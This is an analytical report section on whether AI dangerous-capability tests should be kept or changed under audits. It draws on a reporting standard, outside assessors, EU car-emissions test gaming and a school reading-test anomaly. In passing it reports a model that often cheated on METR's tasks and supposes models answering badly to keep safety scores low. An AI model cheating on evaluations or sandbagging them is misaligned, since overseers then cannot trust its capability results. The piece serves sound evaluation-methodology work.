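Auditors and readers can't judge a changed test unless the developer describes it properly. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological benchmarks. They wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard covers how well a developer reports a test, but not whether the test itself is good.

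The standard consists of questions about the developer's report. They cover details of the test, such as the number of questions and the grading method, as well as the exact version of the model, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results. If the developer compares the model with people, the report should describe who they were and how their test differed from the model's.

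Under the standard, the report should state which results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. This would expose a test that has outlived its purpose, because an honest developer would have to say that no score the model is likely to get on a saturated test would rule anything out. The developer could still publish the score for comparison, but readers would not mistake it for evidence of safety. The report should also state what evidence would prove the overall conclusion wrong, and whether the developer set those conditions in advance. The ratings that Anthropic's biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 would have been more convincing if Anthropic had stated this.

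McCaslin and colleagues support changing tests because changes can make them more valuable, but point out that outsiders can't follow the changes unless the developer documents them well. Their example is ProtocolQA, a public benchmark whose multiple-choice questions OpenAI made open-ended so the test would be harder and more realistic.

Their summary checklist has no question about changes since the previous report. A developer could answer every question correctly for two successive models, and a reader would still have to compare the reports line by line to find that the number of test questions or the source of the threshold had changed. The EU's changelog covers updates to one model's report but not differences between models. Each system card could fill both gaps with a short list of the tests that are new, changed or gone since the last card, with a reason for each. This would take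 little effort because the developer already has the information.

When publishing certain details would help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The same arrangement would work for continuity, because an institute that had seen two versions of a secret test could confirm that they were similar enough to compare.

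### Power's objection to auditing

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting professor Michael Power, argues that auditors can rarely observe the quality of an organisation's work directly, so they examine its records and control procedures instead. Organisations respond by reshaping their work to produce records that auditors can check, and the work that leaves the best records may not be the work that matters most. An auditor can more easily check a fixed question set with a pass mark and three years of results than a biologist's opinion that a model lacks strategic judgment, even if the opinion is better evidence. By this argument, annual audits could lead developers to keep old tests because they are easy to check.

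METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey shows that expert judgment can be audited if the company records how it was reached and the auditor understands the subject. The survey collected opinions, but METR still found faults in its wording and in how Anthropic counted the answers. Without those records, METR would have had only Anthropic's summary.

The reply depends on having auditors like METR. A firm with less technical knowledge would be more likely to count tests and check boxes, as Power predicts. Illinois's requirement for expertise in frontier AI safety is therefore at least as important as the wording of the audit standard, and few people have that expertise. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that oversees the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

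### Outside assessments so far

Current outside assessments are much looser than the audits that Illinois will require. METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 used 212 benchmark scores supplied by Anthropic, an interview and a few of METR's own tasks. METR was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold, so it had no reason to object if a test was missing.

Continuity in benchmark scores helps outside assessors because a new score means little unless earlier models were tested on the same benchmark under similar conditions. METR did not produce the benchmark scores itself and had to trust Anthropic's settings, which places this part of the assessment towards the lower end of Brundage and colleagues' scale. METR chose its own tasks to look for weaknesses in judgment that the benchmarks might miss, instead of repeating a fixed suite.

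In November 2026, OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for examining how models behave; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. The usefulness of such agreements depends heavily on who chooses the tests and when. If the parties choose the tests before seeing a model, OpenAI can't drop one after an unwelcome result, and the scores can be compared with the next model's. But OpenAI would know what to prepare for, and the assessors would have less time for anything unexpected. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its most important finding was how often the model cheated, which a fixed list of pass rates would have hidden or distorted.

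Given their specialities, the four organisations will probably add mainly new kinds of evidence. Transluce and Goodfire, for instance, are better placed to study why a model gave an answer than to rerun OpenAI's questions about laboratory protocols. The agreements are therefore unlikely to make OpenAI keep the biology sets it is thinking of retiring.

No published case shows a law or an audit forcing a developer to keep an outdated dangerous-capability test. This is weak evidence about the future, because the laws are new and the first compulsory audits in Illinois are more than a year away. A developer might also keep a test to avoid awkward questions without saying so. But the reasons developers have given are comparison with earlier models, parity with human participants, and completeness. After California's law had passed, Anthropic still dropped its research tasks and announced the end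 of its screening test.

Outside critics of Anthropic, such as Ryan Greenblatt, thezvi and the reviewers of the RNA design task, have mostly pressed for harder or better-explained tests. None of them asked the company to bring back a saturated one. An auditor with the same expertise would probably make similar requests, but one who only checked whether the company followed its framework would have no reason to.

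## How car emissions and school testing handled the same choice

Illinois will not require audits of AI developers until 2028, so nobody yet knows how compulsory audits will affect the use of old tests. European car regulators and American school testers have had to decide for decades whether to keep an old test or change it. The regulators kept an outdated emissions test for years, and its official figures increasingly differed from emissions in real driving. The school testers made small changes to a reading test and could no longer compare its results with those from two years earlier.

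### The European driving cycle

From the 1990s, the European Union measured the carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of new cars with the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). A laboratory put the car on rollers and ran it through a fixed pattern of speeds, keeping conditions such as tyre pressure and room temperature within set ranges. *On the Way to "Real-World" CO2 Values* (Dornoff, Tietge and Mock, 2020) describes the NEDC's results as highly reproducible. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024), standard laboratory conditions also make it possible to compare car models. An AI auditor would likewise want a test to give reproducible results and allow comparison between models.

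The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared the official figures with the fuel drivers used. Nearly all the carbon in fuel becomes CO2, so fuel records show a car's real emissions. Its report *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 sources covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. New cars emitted about 8% more CO2 on the road than in the test in 2001, and 39% more in 2017.

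The table shows their estimates of average emissions in grams per kilometre. The road figures come from one of the 15 sources, Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers record their fuel use, so the gap differs slightly from the combined figure.

| Year | Official average | Estimated average on the road | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
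| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

The EU adopted binding limits on car emissions in 2009. Over the next eight years, emissions fell by 18% in the official figures and by about 5% on the road. Anyone who looked only at the official figures would have concluded that the limits were working well.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. A summary of the 2017 edition of the ICCT's *From laboratory to road* gives 42% for 2016, the 2019 paper gives 40% for the same year, and the ICCT's latest report gives about 37%. The ICCT changed its mix of data between editions, so its own estimates are hard to compare. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a journal review, also reports a growing difference of 30–40%.

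Some of the growth in the gap came from equipment such as air conditioning, which uses fuel on the road but is switched off in the laboratory. Tietge and colleagues attribute most of the growth to carmakers' use of loopholes and tolerances in the test. For example, a carmaker could fully charge the battery before the test so the engine had less charging to do. Carmakers also measured the air and rolling resistance that the laboratory simulated, and independent testers got higher values. The gap tended to jump when a carmaker launched a new generation of a model, which fits this explanation.

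The test procedure had hardly changed, but carmakers had adapted their cars, and how they applied the rules, to suit it. Dornoff and colleagues conclude that the official values became less realistic and less comparable between models and years. Regulators who keep a test unchanged to preserve comparability can therefore lose it anyway if the companies they test know the procedure and benefit from good results.

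This part of the history carries over well to dangerous-capability tests, because a developer that wants to rule out a danger also benefits from a low score. A developer could train a model to answer badly, but it is more likely that nobody works hard to raise the score. Refusals can also lower a score unintentionally, so OpenAI counts them as correct.

### Why regulators kept the old cycle

A United Nations subcommittee decided to develop a better test in 2007, and the UN adopted the first version in 2014. The EU began using it in 2017 but did not move its emissions targets to the new units until 2021.

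By then, many rules relied on figures from the old test. The EU's average target was 130 g/km for 2015 and 95 g/km for 2020, both measured on the NEDC. An EU regulation kept the 95 g/km target on the old test until 31 December 2020 (EUR-Lex, 2025). Many member states also based car taxes on the official values. The same car would usually get a higher figure on a more realistic test, so its owner could owe more tax and its maker could miss a target.

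Keeping the NEDC was expensive too. Tietge and colleagues estimate that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption cost the average new-car buyer about €400 a year in unexpected fuel. They cite an estimate that 11 European countries together lost about €10 billion in tax revenue in 2016. Carmakers that reported more realistic figures had to spend more to meet the same targets.

Far fewer rules depend on AI tests. No tax is based on a virology score, and a developer can usually rewrite its own safety framework within weeks. But the same dependence can develop if a regulator or an auditor adopts a particular score as its standard. Legislators could avoid this by defining the danger in the law and leaving the choice of test to a body that can change it quickly.

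### Translating new results into old units

The new test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for nearly all new cars a year later. Because the 2020 target still used NEDC units, every car tested on the WLTP also needed an NEDC value.

The simplest solution was to test each car on both cycles. The European Commission rejected this for most cars because it would have doubled the work and let carmakers tune a car for one test and not the other. It used a computer simulation called CO2MPAS instead. Researchers tested 20 cars on both cycles, used commercial software to simulate thousands more tests, and built CO2MPAS from the results. They then checked it against another 48 cars.

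According to Dornoff and colleagues, the procedure for a typical car worked as follows:

1. The carmaker declared a WLTP value and an NEDC value.
2. A testing organisation measured the car on the WLTP. The measured value had to be below the declared one.
3. CO2MPAS adjusted its model of the car until it reproduced the WLTP measurements, and then simulated the NEDC.
4. If the simulated NEDC value was no more than 4% above the declared one, the declared value became official. Otherwise, the carmaker had to accept the simulated value or pay for a physical NEDC test.
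5. The software also picked about 10% of vehicle families at random for a physical check.

If the simulation gave 100 g/km, a carmaker that had declared 97 could keep its figure, because 100 is 3.1% higher, but a declaration of 95 would fail, because 100 is 5.3% higher.

The Commission and the member states also decided that the translation should treat the battery as fully charged at the start, as carmakers had arranged under the old test. The new test prohibited that practice, but carmakers still got credit for it in the translated values. An accurate translation into old units has to reproduce the old test's faults, because the NEDC targets were based on results that included them.

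No single factor would have converted NEDC values to WLTP values for all cars. Dornoff and colleagues analysed about 3.8 million cars registered in 2018 that had both values. The WLTP value was 21% higher on average, but the gap was 19% for petrol cars and 24% for diesel cars, and it ranged from 15% for Hyundai to 24% for Nissan. A single conversion factor would not have worked for Anthropic's two versions of the Virology Capabilities Test either.

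### How carmakers could game the translation

The translation also affected later targets. For 2021 to 2024, the EU converted each carmaker's old NEDC target into a WLTP target, using the ratio between the WLTP and NEDC values that the carmaker declared for its 2020 cars. A higher ratio meant a looser target, so carmakers could loosen their targets by declaring a low NEDC value, a high WLTP value, or both.

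Neither step was risky for carmakers. Dornoff and colleagues point out that physical NEDC tests were repeatable to within 1%, so a carmaker that knew its car's real emissions could safely use most of the 4% margin. The rules set no upper limit on the declared WLTP value because regulators had assumed that no carmaker would want its cars to look worse. In 2020, the WLTP value didn't count towards the target, and most buyers didn't know what a normal value was.

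A hypothetical carmaker's cars actually emit 100 g/km on the old test and 120 on the new one, a ratio of 1.2, so its old target of 95 becomes 114. If it declares 96.2 and 125.4 instead, the ratio is 1.30 and the target becomes about 124, almost 10 g/km higher for the same cars. From 2021, it can declare the true 120 and be below its target.

The Commission found evidence of this in 2018. *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*, published by the BVRLA, a British vehicle rental and leasing trade body, reports that the Commission's scientists examined 114 sets of data and found that declared WLTP values were on average 4.5% higher than measured ones. On the old test, declared values had typically been about 4% lower than measured. In the worst case, according to Dornoff and colleagues, the declared WLTP value was 13% too high.

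Some measured values were also inflated. Two cars started the WLTP with a discharged battery and the start-stop system switched off. The Commission estimated that this raised their results by about 5%. Manufacturers denied any manipulation, and three or four suspicious cars are too few to show how common it was. But the declared values are harder to explain as accidents, because on average they erred in the manufacturers' favor on both tests.

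Transport & Environment, the campaign group that obtained the Commission's documents, estimates in *Documents reveal* that inflated values could have weakened the proposed 2025 target by 57%. A 15% cut from the inflated starting point would have been only a 6.5% cut from the true one, which implies a starting point 10% too high. If the starting point had been inflated by only the 4.5% average, the 15% cut would have become a cut of about 11%, still a substantial loss.

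The EU fixed part of the problem before it set the later targets. From December 2018, carmakers had to use the same gearshift strategy and keep fuel-saving devices switched on in both tests, and to report both measured and declared WLTP values. The EU based its targets from 2025 on measured values. Suarez, Komnos and colleagues (2023), in *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles*, used measured values to calculate a 2021 reference value of 110.1 g/km. The target that applied from 2021 to 2024 was 115.1 g/km, because the law already tied it to declared values. Overstated declared values may explain part of the difference, but the two calculations differ in other ways too.

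An AI developer could have the same opportunity when it replaces a test. Suppose its framework treats a model as safe below 50% on an old test, and it uses an existing model to find the equivalent threshold on a new test. If it elicits the existing model poorly on the old test and thoroughly on the new one, the new threshold will be too high, and later models can stay below it with ordinary elicitation. There is no published case of a developer doing this. The precautions would be much the same as the EU's. The developer would use identical settings on both tests, and an outsider would measure the scores used to set the new threshold. The developer should also commit to a method before anyone knows what result it will give.

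### What the new cycle changed

The WLTP was more realistic than the old test. In a small sample of 2018 cars, Dornoff and colleagues found that emissions on the road were about 14% above the official value for cars approved under the WLTP and about 40% above it for cars approved under the old test.

However, the gap has started growing again. New cars in the EU have had to carry fuel-use meters since 2021, and *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used meter data from about 8 million cars. For combustion cars, including hybrids that can't be plugged in, the gap rose from 18% for those registered in 2021 to 19% for those registered in 2023. For plug-in hybrids it rose from 265% to 401%, mainly because the test assumes that people drive them on electricity much more than they do. A more realistic test can therefore still fail badly on a new kind of product,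 as reading transcripts did on the first reasoning models.

Regulators now have a measure that doesn't depend on the test. The European Environment Agency publishes the meter results, and the Commission uses them to track whether the WLTP is becoming less realistic. Dangerous-capability tests have no equivalent, because developers hope the harm will never happen and so can't compare a score with the number of attacks. Laboratory trials like the one by Hong and colleagues come closest, but they are slow and use harmless materials. For AI research, where the outcome is legal and frequent, a company can at least measure how fast its own work is going.

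The European Court of Auditors visited three countries and found that the authorities in two of them had not made the required checks on carmakers. It concluded that there was too little assurance that the declared CO2 values were correct. An AI law that required good tests could fail in the same way if auditors accepted a developer's scores without repeating any of the tests.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

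The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils to measure what pupils nationwide know. Its reading trend did not decide whether any pupil passed or any product went on sale, so there was no clear incentive to game it as the companies had gamed their tests. NAEP ran into trouble for a different reason.

In 1987, NAEP's staff found that reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds had dropped sharply between 1984 and 1986. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that 13-year-olds had improved slightly over the same period. It was hard to believe that only the youngest and oldest groups had become much worse readers in two years. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that the 1986 results were apparently the first such abnormal ones in the assessment's 18-year history, and that the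 investigation delayed publication by at least four months.

Investigators soon suspected the test. In June 1988, Education Week reported that they blamed changes in its design (*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, 1988). NAEP published the 1986 results without comparing them with earlier years, according to Education Week (1990). It also arranged to test pupils again in 1988 to find out whether the drop was real.

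The 1988 study gave one group of pupils the 1984 materials and procedures and a comparable group the 1986 ones. Because both groups took the test in the same year, a difference in their scores had to come from the test or from chance. In an invented example, the average drops from 300 in 1984 to 292 in 1986. In 1988, the group with the 1984 version scores 299 and the group with the 1986 version scores 293. The new version then accounts for 6 points of the original 8-point drop, and only 2 points need another explanation.

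*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reported the analysis. The questions had mostly stayed the same, but their order and the material around them had changed. Zwick (1992) attributes the drop partly to such changes and writes that NAEP became much more cautious about changes that seemed unimportant. Albert Beaton, the lead author of the 1988 report, concluded that anyone who wants to measure change should not change the measure.

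The rule applies to AI tests because scores can depend on small details of the software, the time limit or the grading. But NAEP noticed its problem only because scores dropped sharply in two years, and a whole country's reading ability rarely changes that fast. AI models' time horizons have doubled every few months, so a large rise between two models looks normal even if a new test setting caused half of it. AI evaluators can't count on a strange result to reveal a problem, so they have to check the effect of each change even when the scores look reasonable.

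AI evaluators can compare old and new versions of a test more easily than NAEP could. A pupil who has answered a set of questions will probably remember some of them, and a 9-year-old from 1984 was 13 by 1988, so NAEP needed new groups of pupils for each version. A stored AI model doesn't age or remember the previous run, so an evaluator can give the same model both versions as often as the budget allows. METR did this with five models when it changed its testing software. If an unchanged model's scores on the two versions differ by more than the usual variation between runs, the difference comes from the test.

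### A trend test beside a main test

Beaton's rule isn't enough on its own, because schools change what they teach. Zwick describes the dilemma as how to measure changes in performance while keeping up with advances in curriculum and testing. A test that never changed would eventually measure skills and use texts that schools had abandoned.

NAEP handled the choice by running two tests. The long-term trend test kept its questions and procedures as stable as possible so that testers could compare pupils with those of earlier decades. The main test followed the current curriculum, and its designers could change its content and format. But they kept its 1992 reading objectives for the 1994 and 1998 assessments, which allowed comparisons over shorter periods.

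Running both tests costs more than running one. They can also show different trends because they measure somewhat different skills, so the public has to understand why the same country has two reading results. But because neither test has to do both jobs, the designers can improve the main test without breaking the long record.

By 2004, NAEP wanted to modernise the trend test by replacing outdated material, dropping "I don't know" as an answer option and allowing special arrangements for pupils with disabilities. It randomly assigned pupils to the old or the revised version and used the results to link the two so that the trend could continue. The 1988 study had used the same method after publication was delayed, but this time NAEP used it before relying on the new version.

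AI evaluators already do something similar on a small scale. Anthropic uses old and new scores on its RNA task, and AISI uses small and large token budgets. In both cases, the evaluator can keep using the old measure without limiting what it learns from the new one.

NAEP's trend test is harder to copy for AI over many years. Pupils' average reading scores stay well inside the test's range, so NAEP could use much the same questions for years and still detect a rise or fall. AI models reach the top of a test's range too quickly for that, so a trend test for AI would have to be a series of linked tests.

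Every link between tests adds some error. Suppose each link adds a typical error of 0.2 on the ability scale used in item response theory, and the errors are independent. After nine links, the typical error is 0.6 (0.2 × √9), enough to change a model's estimated chance of succeeding at a task from 50% to about 65%. Neighbouring models would still be easy to compare, but a comparison across the whole chain would be much less precise. Evaluators could reduce the error by giving each new test to several older models, including some from well before the latest link.
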